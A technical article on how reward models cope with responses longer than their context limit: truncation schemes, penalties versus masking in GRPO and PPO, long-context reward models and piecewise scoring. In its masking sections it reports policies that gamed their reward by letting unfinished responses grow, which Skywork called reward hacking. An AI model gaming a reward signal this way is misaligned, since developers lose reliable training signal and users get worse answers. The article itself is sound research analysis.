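Math solutions often restate the quantities in the problem, so a reward model can partly reconstruct a missing question. It cannot do this for a reply such as "Yes, you can take both together", which may be good or dangerous advice depending on which medicines the user named.

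### When the prompt fills the limit

Suppose a user pastes in a contract and asks for a summary, and the prompt and template fill the reward model's 2,048-token context. The policy writes four summaries of 200 tokens each. Right truncation removes all four, so the reward model receives the same input each time and returns the same score, even if one summary is accurate and another invents a clause.

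The same thing can happen while developers train the reward model. If right truncation removes both responses in a preference pair, the two inputs are identical, and so are their scores, whatever the network's weights. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 1/2, and the loss is

−log(1/2) ≈ 0.69

Changing the weights cannot change this number, so the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. The pair still counts toward the average loss, so the model appears to learn more slowly than it does.

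Developers also use reward models to filter datasets, often by keeping the highest-scoring responses across many prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score for one prompt does not change the ranking within that prompt but can change which responses the filter keeps. In the contract example, the filter would keep or discard all four summaries together (unless the cutoff fell exactly on their shared score), depending only on how the reward model scored the contract.

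A slightly shorter prompt causes a milder version of the problem. If the prompt and template take up 1,900 tokens, the reward model scores only the first 148 tokens of each response. Responses from one policy often begin alike, and any two with the same first 148 tokens get the same score.

Left truncation handles this case much better because it removes the first 200 tokens of the contract prompt and keeps each summary whole. But if those tokens contained the user's instructions, the reward model has to score the summary without them. Developers can also filter out overlong prompts before training. verl has an option for this, which is off by default.

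### Cutting the middle

Software can also keep both ends and remove the middle. In the running example, keeping 1,024 tokens from each end gives the reward model the 320 tokens of prompt and template, the first 704 tokens of the response and the last 1,024. This again removes 1,272 tokens, now tokens 705 to 1,976 of the response.

This works fairly well for the mortgage question from earlier. The reward model receives the user's figures, the interest rate that the response miscopied at around token 400, and the final recommendation. It doesn't receive many of the calculations that connect them, so it could detect the wrong rate but might be unable to determine whether the error affected the recommendation.

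The table shows whether the text needed to detect each kind of failure reaches the reward model in the running example.

| Failure | Cut the end | Cut the beginning | Cut the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at token 2,500 | Hidden | Included | Included |
| Harmful ending | Hidden | Included | Included |
| Irrelevant answer | Included | Hidden, because the question is gone | Included |
| Bad opening | Included | Hidden | Included |
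| Contradiction between start and end | Hidden | Hidden | Included |
| Error at token 1,300 | Included | Included | Hidden |

A reward model can detect a contradiction only if it receives both of the conflicting statements, so neither left nor right truncation helps with that failure. The weakness of the middle cut, shown in the last row, is that it removes all of tokens 953 to 1,728 of the response, which left and right truncation both keep.

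A middle cut also joins two passages that were not originally adjacent, so the text may jump from one half-finished calculation into another. The reward model may then lower the score for incoherence that the software introduced. Xu and colleagues found that disrupting the flow of reasoning changed scores significantly. A marker such as "text omitted" would show the gap and add only a few tokens, but a reward model trained only on complete texts may not treat it as a sign that text was removed.

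Developers who want to cut the middle out of a response generally have to write the code themselves. Hugging Face's maintainers turned down a request for a middle option in 2022 because they saw too little demand, according to a discussion reposted by Lightrun. The middle setting in verl applies only to prompts.

An equal split works badly with longer prompts. Suppose the prompt takes up 1,500 tokens and the response 3,000. Keeping the first and last 1,024 tokens removes the opening of the response and the last 476 tokens of the prompt, which in a conversation probably include the latest question. Keeping the whole prompt and cutting only the middle of the response is safer. In the running example, that leaves 1,728 tokens for the response, or 864 from each end.

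### Getting more from a fixed limit

If the prompt is long, the simplest remedy is to shorten it before cutting the response. For example, a conversation with 1,020 tokens of prompt and template and a 1,500-token response exceeds the limit by 472 tokens. Removing the 472 oldest tokens of conversation leaves room for the entire response. This doesn't work for the running example, where the response would still be 952 tokens too long even with the whole prompt removed.

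Shortening the prompt can remove something the answer depends on. Dou and colleagues found that the information needed to judge a response tends to appear near the end of the context, but some of it appears elsewhere. If a user mentions a peanut allergy in the first message and asks for a recipe ten messages later, a reward model that receives only the recent messages cannot penalize a recipe with peanuts.

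A badly shortened prompt may be worse than none. When Xu and colleagues paired solutions with the wrong questions, the 1-billion-parameter model's average fell to 24.0%, compared with 32.2% when the question was missing and 24.8% with no reward model at all. A cut that removes the word "not" or one condition from a question could have a similar effect, so removing whole messages is safer than cutting at an arbitrary token. If developers shorten the prompt before the policy writes, as Huang and colleagues did, the policy doesn't see the removed text either.

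Another approach is to give the prompt and the response separate budgets, so that neither can crowd out the other. For example, a developer could reserve 512 tokens for the prompt and template and 1,536 for the response. With strict budgets, the running example would leave 192 tokens of the prompt's share unused while the software cut the response to 1,536. Letting each part borrow what the other does not need avoids this waste. If P and R are the two budgets and P + R = L, then

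prompt tokens kept = min(p, max(P, L − n))

response tokens kept = min(n, max(R, L − p))

In the running example, this keeps the whole prompt and 1,728 tokens of the response. In the contract example, it keeps 1,848 tokens of the prompt and all 200 tokens of each summary. If a 2,048-token prompt came with a 3,000-token response, each part would get exactly its budget.

Some existing software supports parts of this approach. Hugging Face's *test dpo trainer*, older test code for TRL's DPO trainer, sets one limit for the prompt and another for each response. The current trainer has only a combined limit. Hugging Face's *Padding and truncation* describes three options for shortening a pair of texts: "only_first" shortens the first, "only_second" shortens the second, and "longest_first" repeatedly removes a token from whichever is longer. With a 2,048-token limit, a 2,500-token prompt and a 3,000-token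 response, "longest_first" would leave about 1,024 tokens of each.

These pair options require the prompt and response to be passed as separate texts. Many pipelines, including verl's older reward worker, join them with a chat template before tokenizing. In those pipelines, a developer who wants separate budgets has to decide where to cut each part, shorten both, and then apply the template, leaving room for the template's own tokens. For chat, it is reasonable to remove old messages from the prompt and cut the middle of the response, but separate budgets alone do not reduce the number of tokens cut.

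When software cuts the end of a response, it can put the end token back. PyTorch's truncation function can do this by replacing the last token it keeps, which removes one more token of the response and makes the response look as if the policy finished there. If a chat template closes a turn with several tokens, the software has to restore all of them.

Restoring the end token helps only if the reward model was trained to produce its score there. Cheng and colleagues found that their LLaMA reward models were clearly more accurate when they took the score from the last ordinary token instead of an end token added after it. They suggest that LLaMA had not learned to use an end token in its original training and that fewer than 200,000 preference pairs were not enough to teach it. Adding an end token could therefore make the scores of a model like theirs worse. The models in *A General Language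 Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by contrast, did better with a special final token.

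## Refusing to score a response that does not fit

Whichever part of an overlong response the software removes, the reward model scores only a fragment, and some developers would rather have no score at all. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, warns that when a policy's answers are often cut off, the reward model receives unfamiliar inputs and its scores become unpredictable. It recommends scoring a response only at its end token and penalizing the policy if there isn't one. This advice concerns the generation limit, but the reasoning also applies when software cuts the end off a finished response to fit the reward model's context limit, because the fragment has usually lost its end token too.

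A developer who refuses to score truncated responses needs another way to handle overlong ones. The options are to prevent them, stop with an error, give them a fixed low score, drop them, or keep them in the batch but mask them (leave them out of the policy update).

### Matching the limits in advance

One option is to limit prompts and responses so that the longest of each, plus the template, fit within the scoring limit. OpenAI used limits of this kind for InstructGPT, an early chatbot-like model trained with RLHF. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its language models and policies had a context length of 2k tokens, and OpenAI removed prompts longer than 1k and capped responses at 1k. The reward models had the same architecture, so their context length was probably the same, though the paper doesn't give it separately. The filter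 probably removed few prompts, since those for the reinforcement-learning step averaged 166 tokens and three quarters had 179 or fewer, although the longest had 2,044.

Matching the generation limit to the scoring limit restricts responses more when prompts vary in length and answers are long. With a scoring limit of 2,048 tokens and prompts of up to 1,020 tokens including the template, a single generation limit has to be 1,028 tokens, even though a 320-token prompt leaves room for 1,728. Setting the limit separately for each prompt allows the longer response. But the 3,000-token answer to the mortgage question still doesn't fit, so generation stops before the recommendation.

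When the policy's length limit matches the reward model's, a response that would have been too long is cut off during generation. The reward model receives everything the policy wrote, but the developer still needs a rule for unfinished answers.

### Errors and fixed scores

An error is useful in a short test before training because it shows immediately that the limits don't match. It is less practical in a long training run. If one response in a thousand is too long, a batch of 512 has a 40% chance of containing at least one, so the run would probably stop within a few batches. A developer might then catch the error and substitute a score of 0, but this is also a fixed score, and it may be too high.

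Huang and colleagues gave responses without an end token a fixed score of −1, while *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) suggests a large negative number such as −10. The right value depends on the reward model. NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scored a correct sum at about −3.28, so a penalty of −1 would have ranked a response it never scored above that correct answer.

The choice is easier when scores have a known minimum. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 to a correct response no longer than a threshold τ, and 0 to everything else. A complete, correct answer that is too long therefore gets 0, as it would under a fixed penalty at the scoring limit. The paper reports that such a simple rule can achieve state-of-the-art trade-offs between accuracy and length when the rest of the training objective suits it.

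In *MR. Judge*, Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to a generative judge, a model that reads an image, a question and several candidate answers, then reasons in writing before picking the best one. They train the judge with a reward that is 90% for picking correctly and 10% for using the right format. At first the format reward stalled or fell because the judge repeated itself or never finished reasoning. They then set the total reward to 0 whenever the judge's output exceeded a maximum length (1,024 worked best), and both parts of the reward began to climb. The judge is the policy in this training, so the result supports using fixed scores to control what a model writes, but it doesn't show how to handle a long text that a judge has to read.

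A penalty can also begin before the limit. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training models to reason, calls this soft overlong punishment. For a response of n tokens, a maximum M and a warning zone of W tokens, it adds

- 0 if n ≤ M − W
- (M − W − n) / W if M − W < n ≤ M
- −1 if n > M

DAPO set M to 20,480 and W to 4,096, so a response of 18,432 tokens lost half a point. Those numbers apply to the generation limit, but a developer could set M to the room the reward model has left after the prompt. With M at 1,728 and W at 400, a response would start losing points at 1,328 tokens, when all of it would still fit in the reward model's context. The size of the penalty would again have to suit the reward model's scores.

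### Eight responses, two of them too long

Many pipelines use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares their scores. Each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the mortgage question. Six fit within the scoring limit, and the reward model gives two of them a 1, two a 2 and two a 3. The other two are too long. If the software cuts off their ends, the reward model gives each fluent opening a 4. The table shows the advantages under five rules.

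| Rule for the two overlong responses | Responses scoring 1 | Responses scoring 2 | Responses scoring 3 | Overlong responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the prefix (4 each) | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| Drop them | −1.22 | 0 | +1.22 | None |
| Fixed score of −2 | 0 | +0.53 | +1.07 | −1.60 |
| Fixed score of −10 | +0.38 | +0.57 | +0.76 | −1.72 |
| Count them as −2 in the mean, then mask them | 0 | +0.53 | +1.07 | 0 |

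Scoring the prefixes makes the two partly read responses the best in the group. It also lowers the advantages of the other responses, so that a response scoring 2 becomes less likely. If each prefix had scored −2, which can happen when the text is cut mid-sentence, the advantages would have been the same as with a deliberate penalty of −2. But nobody would have chosen that score, and cutting at a different token could change it.

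When the developer drops the two responses, the advantages of the other six add up to zero. Training then favors the good ones over the bad ones but, unlike training with the fixed scores, creates no overall preference for fitting within the limit.

Increasing the penalty from −2 to −10 hardly strengthens the push against long responses. When two of eight responses are penalized, the standard deviation grows with the penalty, so the advantage of those two can never fall below −√3, or about −1.73. The larger penalty mostly weakens the signal from the reward model's scores for the other six, shrinking the gap between their highest and lowest advantages from 1.07 to 0.38.

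Both approaches fail when most responses in a group are too long. If only two responses remain after dropping, their advantages are +1 and −1 however close their scores were. If all eight are too long, a fixed score gives them all an advantage of zero. In *DLER* (2025), which trains models to reason in fewer tokens, all 16 responses scored zero for a substantial fraction of prompts, mainly because they were too long. *DLER* discards such prompts, along with those on which every response succeeds, and samples more until the batch is full. As a result, training starts with problems that have short solutions and adds harder ones as the policy becomes more concise.

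### What exclusion does to the policy

The main objection to dropping or masking overlong responses comes from kalomaze's blog post *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* (rollouts are the responses a policy writes during training). Excluding long responses makes training differ systematically from use, because users of the finished model don't filter them out. It also gives the policy no reason to stop writing them. Harder problems tend to need longer answers, so exclusion may also remove the cases the policy could learn most from.

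Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, derive the effect for PPO. PPO trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the score that the policy can expect, and then updates the policy according to how far each actual score R is from the prediction. Let C mean that the response finished within the limit. If developers exclude unfinished responses from the training of both networks, an accurate critic predicts V = E[R | C], the average score of finished responses only. Treating each response y to prompt x as a single action, the policy's expected update is

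E[(R − V) · ∇log π(y | x) | C] = ∇E[R | C]

The right side is the direction that most increases the average score among finished responses. It gives no direct credit for finishing. For example, suppose one policy keeps 90% of its responses within the limit, with an average score of 2.0, and another keeps only 30% within it, with an average of 2.2. By this measure, the second policy is better. If each response over the limit is instead scored −2, the averages over all responses are 1.6 and −0.74, and the first policy is clearly better.

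Zhou and colleagues observed this drift when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a generation limit of 32,768 tokens. The average reward of finished responses rose while the unfinished share approached 100%. Excluding unfinished responses from the policy's update but keeping them for the critic worked better. The critic then predicts the average over all responses, and the expected update gains a term:

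(V_finished − V_all) · ∇log P(C)

If finished responses score better than the average response, this term pushes the policy to finish its responses. The last row of the eight-response table shows the same mechanism. The two masked responses lower the mean, so the other six have an average advantage of about +0.53, compared with 0 when the masked responses are dropped.

This version was also unstable. Truncation spiked and reward dropped near step 160, and in a similar experiment on math problems it eventually collapsed. Keeping every response in both updates led to repeated collapses on the programming problems. Handling overlong responses correctly is evidently not enough to make PPO stable, though most of these comparisons rest on one run per method.

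Defenders of masking reply that a score for a response nobody could fully judge is noise. *DAPO* argues that a penalty can punish sound reasoning merely for being long, which may give the policy a misleading signal about whether the reasoning was valid. In its experiments, the model's score on AIME 2024, a math competition, rose from 30 to 36 when truncated responses were masked instead of penalized. Adding the soft penalty later raised the score from 38 to 41. According to verl's documentation, which kalomaze quotes, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, did not use the mask. kalomaze also objects that masked responses still influence the mean that training compares the other responses against.

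The noise argument is right about individual responses, because a fixed penalty does not reflect whether a particular long answer was good. But masking affects the policy as a whole even though it assigns no score, and the derivation by Zhou and colleagues shows that more data would not average that effect away.

### Skywork's masking experiments

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* has the nearest evidence on how these rules compare. Its experiments concern the generation limit. The reward comes from a program that checks the final answer, not from a reward model, so a truncated response normally gets 0.

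The report splits the quantity that training raises into two factors for each prompt:

expected reward = P(response fits) × accuracy of responses that fit

The policy can raise overall accuracy by finishing more responses within the limit or by getting more of the finished ones right. In a run with a limit of 8K tokens, about 40% of responses were truncated at first. Over the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose because the policy finished more often, even though accuracy among the complete responses fell sharply.

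*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* then tested whether masking would make the policy concentrate on accuracy. All three runs started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with the 8K limit, batches of 256 and 16 responses per prompt. The first used no mask, so truncated responses counted as failures. The second removed truncated responses before computing the group mean, as in the "drop them" row of the table. The third included them in the mean and then set their advantages to zero.

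Removing truncated responses before computing the mean raised accuracy among complete responses, as intended. But the share of truncated responses rose steadily and overall accuracy fell, which the report calls "a form of reward hacking". Masking after the mean gave results between the other two. On AIME 2024 with a limit of 32K, where truncation is rare, all three models had the same accuracy, so neither mask had improved reasoning. The report suggests that removing so many responses may have hurt the first mask's results by shrinking the effective batch. Training without a mask also shortened the answers. In the related 8K run, the average length fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with comparable accuracy at 32K. Skywork used no mask in its final recipe.

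### When masking helps

The best rule seems to depend on how many responses are too long. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared masking with a negative reward at four successive generation limits. At 8K, where about 30% of responses were too long at the start, masking helped noticeably, contrary to Skywork's result. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, penalizing was better:

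| Test | Masked | Penalized |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 45.1 | 48.0 |

The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.7 for its AIME 2024 scores, so the difference of 1.2 on that test could easily be chance. The programming result is stronger, and the gap persisted when the models could write up to 64K tokens.

*Part I* (2025), a comparison of common reinforcement-learning techniques, likewise found that masking helped substantially at 8K but led to longer responses at 20K. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), on models that write code, tested a compromise: it masked a response at the limit only if it met certain conditions, such as being neither incorrect nor repetitive. The more responses it masked, the faster outputs grew toward the limit. Selective masking was more stable and reached higher final performance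 than masking all or none of the responses at the limit.

These results only partly apply to a scoring limit. A response that hits the generation limit is unfinished, so calling it a failure is often accurate. One that exceeds only the scoring limit may be complete and correct, so a fixed penalty is wrong more often and the case for masking is stronger. But masking removes the pressure to stay within either limit, and at a scoring limit the policy can drift toward responses that never receive a score.

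Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a fixed baseline, masking overlong responses introduces an error into the policy's update that is at most proportional to the probability of truncation. If 1% of responses are too long, masking them probably does little harm as long as that share stays steady. If 30% are too long, masking ignores a large part of what the policy does, while a penalty trains the policy to keep its answers within the reward model's limit. Such a penalty is reasonable for a summarizer, but it would train a policy meant to write 3,000-token answers to avoid the task.

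## Reading the whole response

A developer who wants 3,000-token answers can try to have the reward model process each answer in full, either by raising the scoring limit or by splitting the answer into pieces that fit, scoring each piece and combining the scores.

### What a longer limit gains

Coding agents show how much a short limit can cost, because the record of their work is often far longer than a chatbot's answer. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model to read everything an agent did while trying to fix a software bug and to answer YES or NO to whether the fix worked. The score is

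P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

In one test, the reward model chose among 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks. It could not score attempts that exceeded its context limit, so it could not choose them.

| Scoring limit | Attempts scored | Tasks solved by the chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 16K | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32K | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64K | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128K | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256K | 100% | 74.4% |

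The agent appears to be Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solves 67.0% of the tasks in a single attempt. With a 16K context limit, choosing among 32 attempts was therefore no better than making one. Hard tasks tend to produce the longest records, so a short limit excludes correct solutions to the tasks that have the fewest.

Length alone may not explain the whole gain. Raising the limit from 128K to 256K allowed only about 80 more of the 16,000 attempts to fit, yet seven more tasks were solved, and some of that increase may be chance. Still, Shum and colleagues list four earlier reward models for coding agents, three with limits of 32K and one with a limit of 76K. Seven out of eight of the 16,000 attempts would not fit within 32K.

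A long limit does not guarantee useful scores. Shum and colleagues also compared two reward models with a 256K limit that were about equally good at picking the best attempt. Training an agent went smoothly with one but became unstable and collapsed with the other. The second model was worse at separating successes from failures across all attempts, and its scores were less accurate estimates of the probability of success.

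### Accepting more tokens and judging them well

Raising the limit can be as easy as changing one setting, because the language models that reward models are built on usually accept far more text than reward-model training uses. NVIDIA's 2025 reward model, for example, accepts 128,000 tokens but was trained on conversations of about 4,000. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *OpenGenAlign*, set a maximum training length of 4,096 tokens for a reward model that scores "long-context" answers and summaries, although its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, accepts about 128,000. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, chose 16K for their classifier reward models, enough to avoid truncating most of their preference data. A few projects go further. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, trained on sequences of up to 128K, and Shum and colleagues used 256K.

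A model that receives inputs far beyond its training length has to perform a task it wasn't trained on. Transformers use each token's position to relate passages to each other. If no training example exceeded 4,000 tokens, the reward model never learned how to score a response whose conclusion conflicts with a condition 10,000 tokens earlier. Its base model may have learned to connect such distant passages in ordinary text, but the reward model also has to determine how the conflict should affect the score.

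Longer training examples would help, but they are scarce. People need a long time to compare two 20,000-token answers, and Tang and colleagues consider human labeling of long tasks infeasible at scale. Zhang and colleagues, who found no comprehensive preference data for long-context generation, had OpenAI's o3 label 33,000 pairs. In a sample, its choices matched those of human annotators 81% of the time.

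Long inputs also cost more to process. Under causal attention, the network compares each token with itself and every earlier token, so an input of n tokens requires

n(n + 1) / 2

comparisons each time the network applies attention. Going from 2,048 tokens to the 3,320 of the running example raises this from about 2.1 million to 5.5 million. At 32,768 tokens, it is 256 times as high as at 2,048. Much of the remaining computation grows only in proportion to length, so the total cost rises less steeply until inputs become very long.

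The computing requirements can be manageable. Shum and colleagues report that running their model at 256K takes only about twice the GPU memory of a 32K model, and that two A100 GPUs are enough. They add that the delay hardly depends on length, because the model processes the input in parallel and writes a single token. But parallel processing doesn't reduce the total computation, so a busy scoring server will still process fewer long inputs per hour than short ones.

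### LongRM and Long-RewardBench

Tang and colleagues built Long-RewardBench to test reward models on inputs of up to 128K tokens. Most of that length is in the context, such as a document or a codebase, so the benchmark measures how well a model judges an answer about a long text, not how well it judges a long answer.

The benchmark takes its questions, contexts and reference answers from existing datasets, and various language models wrote the responses. An automatic metric compared each response with the reference answer, and the results determined which response should win. For summaries, for example, the metric was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording. The benchmark contains 1,000 pairs and 900 sets of two to four responses to rank, covering seven kinds of task.

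In half of the pairs, one model wrote both responses. To make one worse, Tang and colleagues changed the model's input, for example by removing documents that held the clues, adding thousands of tokens of distracting text, or truncating the context.

Tang and colleagues first tested four generative reward models (judges) on questions about a document and on synthetic reasoning problems. With less than 1K tokens of context, most judges did well. At 4K, all four scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and at 128K Llama-3.3-70B got none of the reasoning problems right. Poor judgment alone is unlikely to explain a score of zero. They attribute scores below chance to output in the wrong format. They also found judges that ignored the context and judges whose explanations contradicted their verdicts.

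Extending the context window did not solve this. Tang and colleagues took Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a judge with a 32K limit, and extended it to 128K by rescaling its position codes, which requires no training, and separately by fine-tuning it on long examples. Both methods helped somewhat with long contexts but clearly reduced its accuracy on RewardBench, where the inputs are short.

Their own method addresses the difficulty of producing good training examples when even strong models judge very long inputs unreliably. They pick out the passages that matter, have a stronger model judge the responses from those alone, and then add the discarded text back. The judge is trained on these full-length inputs, with the stronger model's verdicts as labels.

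A second stage makes the judge's explanations match its verdicts. Several strong models score each response separately, a vote identifies the most and least consistent judgments, and a variant of DPO trains the judge to prefer the consistent ones. Both stages together took at most 36 hours per model on eight A100 GPUs.

The table shows how often several judges chose the right response in a pair, by input length.

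| Judge | 4K | 16K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4% | 27.4% | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B, after both stages | 65.4% | 54.8% | 52.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, after both stages | 60.3% | 55.5% | 64.7% | 87.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9% | 44.5% | 45.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4% | 59.6% | 69.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 57.5% | 64.7% | 80.9% |

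The training improved both small judges' performance on long inputs. On RewardBench, it barely changed Con-J-Qwen2-7B's accuracy but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 81.5% to 78.1%.

Some judges handled long inputs well without this training. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro got their best scores at 128K, though probably not because longer inputs are easier to judge. The mix of tasks changes with length (all of the safety questions have 16K tokens or fewer), so comparing judges within a column is safer than comparing columns.

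Tang and colleagues emphasize that their 8-billion-parameter model matches or beats much larger ones. Over the whole benchmark, including the rankings, Qwen3-8B rose from 31.3% to 43.9%, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 42.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.9%.

It is unclear how far these averages are above chance. The paper puts chance at 37.5%, which is right if a ranking earns credit only when the whole order is correct. But its appendix describes giving partial credit for each response ranked in the correct place. Under that rule, random rankings of two, three and four responses would earn 50%, 33% and 25% on average, and chance for the whole benchmark would be about 43.4%.

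The best result came from a classifier, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which averaged 50.1% before any long-context training and 52.4% after it. Before that training, the classifier was right on about 72% of the pairs, even though its training had stopped at 16K tokens, while the trained Qwen3-8B was right on about 61%. A classifier always outputs a number, so it cannot lose points for formatting. Part of the collapse at long lengths may therefore come from having to write a judgment. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) likewise found that training length mattered for generative reward models but hardly for classifiers.

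*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same group, does include long responses. It tested 13 language models as judges on inputs of 8K to 128K tokens, all within the length each judge accepts. Beyond 32K tokens, most judges became markedly inconsistent when the order of the two candidates was swapped.

In a third of the items, the judge compares long texts that a model wrote in steps to meet a list of constraints. Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly on 87% of these and Llama-3.1-8B on 45%. Newer models often beat older, larger ones, so judges released since then may do better.

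### Splitting the response into pieces

If the limit cannot go up, software can divide the response into overlapping pieces and send each one to the reward model with the complete prompt. Let w be the room for the response in each input (the scoring limit minus the prompt and template), o the overlap, and n the length of the response. The number of pieces is then

(n − o) / (w − o), rounded up

In the running example, w is 1,728. An overlap of 200 tokens gives two pieces, tokens 1 to 1,728 of the response and tokens 1,529 to 3,000. Any passage of up to 200 tokens appears whole in at least one piece.

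This works well for the mortgage question because the reward model can check both the miscopied interest rate in the first piece and the recommendation in the second against the user's figures. Together, the two inputs require about 3.7 million attention comparisons, compared with 5.5 million for the whole text.

Splitting takes more compute when the prompt is long, because every piece needs its own copy of the prompt and template. If these take up 1,900 tokens, only 148 are left for the response. Even with an overlap of 20 tokens, the 3,000-token response becomes 24 pieces, and the reward model has to process about 49,000 tokens to score it.

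Makers of safety classifiers with short windows recommend splitting long inputs. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to manipulate a language model through its input. The classifier reads 512 tokens at a time, and Meta advises users to split longer prompts into segments and scan them in parallel. F5's *Prompt Guard*, the documentation for a security product, explains that the product uses overlapping segments so that the model can capture context that spans a boundary. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, a tool for running an earlier version of Meta's classifier, gives the whole input the highest risk score of any segment.

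That rule suits a classifier that looks for one bad passage anywhere in a text. A reward model also has to judge how good the whole response is, so the scores of the response's pieces are harder to combine.

### Combining the scores

Suppose a 6,000-token response splits into four pieces, and the last contains dangerous instructions. The reward model gives each of the first three pieces a 3 and the last a −5. The table compares this response with three others under different rules.

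| Response | Scores of its pieces | Mean | Minimum | Last piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful ending | 3, 3, 3, −5 | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| Harmful opening | −5, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | −5 | 3 |
| Mediocre throughout | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good, with one dull piece | 3, 3, 0, 3 | 2.25 | 0 | 3 |

The mean ranks both harmful responses above the harmless, mediocre one. It also gives the dangerous piece less weight as the response gets longer. With 15 good pieces before the dangerous one, the mean would rise from 1 to 2.5.

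Using the lowest piece score as the score for the whole response catches harm wherever it is, but it can rank a good response with one dull piece below a mediocre one. It also penalizes length, because a longer response has more pieces that could score low by chance. If the scores of equally good pieces vary with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest of four scores will on average be about 1 point below the pieces' true value, and the lowest of eight about 1.4 points below.

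Using only the last piece catches the harmful ending and takes the score at the real end token. But it gives the response with the harmful opening the same score as the good response, because it in effect keeps the prompt and cuts the beginning of the response, leaving that part unread.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes adding up the scores of separate segments. This is risky with ordinary reward models because their training fixes only the differences between scores, not where zero is. In a sum over k segments, a constant added to every score counts k times, so it can determine whether a longer response wins. Using the mean, the minimum or the last segment's score avoids this problem.

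Developers can also learn the weights from data. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) scores each sentence, combines the scores with attention weights, and trains on preferences between whole responses. It therefore doesn't need human preferences about individual segments, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* notes are hard to obtain. The network still reads the whole response, so this design doesn't avoid a length limit, but a developer could train weights for separately scored pieces in a similar way.

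For long answers, it may be better to use separate rules for safety and quality. A safety classifier could score each piece and keep the worst score, as the tools for Meta's classifier do, while a reward model with a longer context limit scores the quality of the whole answer.

### What splitting loses

A reward model that scores pieces separately cannot compare two passages that never appear in the same piece. If the mortgage answer recommends the fixed-rate loan in its first line and the variable-rate loan in its last, each piece may look sensible. The model could still detect the mistake if it used the prompt to determine which loan is cheaper, but the prompt would not help it detect that a story's main character changes name halfway through.

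Splitting a response also hides its overall structure. If the user asked for exactly ten recommendations, no single piece shows whether there are ten. A response that makes the same argument in every piece may score well each time, and a good summary at the end may look unsupported because the evidence is in an earlier piece.

Splitting a response also means that a reward model trained on whole responses has to score unfinished text. In the running example, the first piece stops without an end token, and the second probably begins mid-sentence. If the model's outputs before the end token are usually negative, as Huang and colleagues found, every piece but the last gets a low score because it has no end token. The minimum score may then reflect where the software split the text rather than the worst passage.

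Splitting a response at natural boundaries helps a little. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) has a judge evaluate each step of a solution separately, partly because all the steps together might exceed the judge's context window. The paper uses a language model to mark where each step ends, because simple rules such as splitting at blank lines fail on code.

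Training the reward model on pieces of responses should help more. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) trains a reward model to score semantically complete segments, each given the text before it. The earlier text would eventually exceed a short context limit, so a developer would have to drop or shorten some of it.

A generative reward model could instead carry a summary from one piece to the next, updating it after each piece. *MemoryRewardBench* describes this method for language models in general. The reward model could then notice that the mortgage answer's last line contradicts its first, but only if the summary had kept the first recommendation.

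## Whether the unread part would change the score

Processing a response in full takes more compute and usually requires a reward model trained on long text. This is only worthwhile if the end of the response would change the score. Some researchers have found that the openings of two responses are usually enough to predict which one people will prefer, which would make cutting the end fairly harmless. Others have found cases where the end completely changes the score. The experiments measured different things, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

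### Evidence that openings suffice

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut the responses in several preference datasets to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their tokens. They trained a reward model on each version, starting from gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, and measured its accuracy on RewardBench. They included SHP, a dataset of human-written responses, to check that their results were not specific to text from language models.

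| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |
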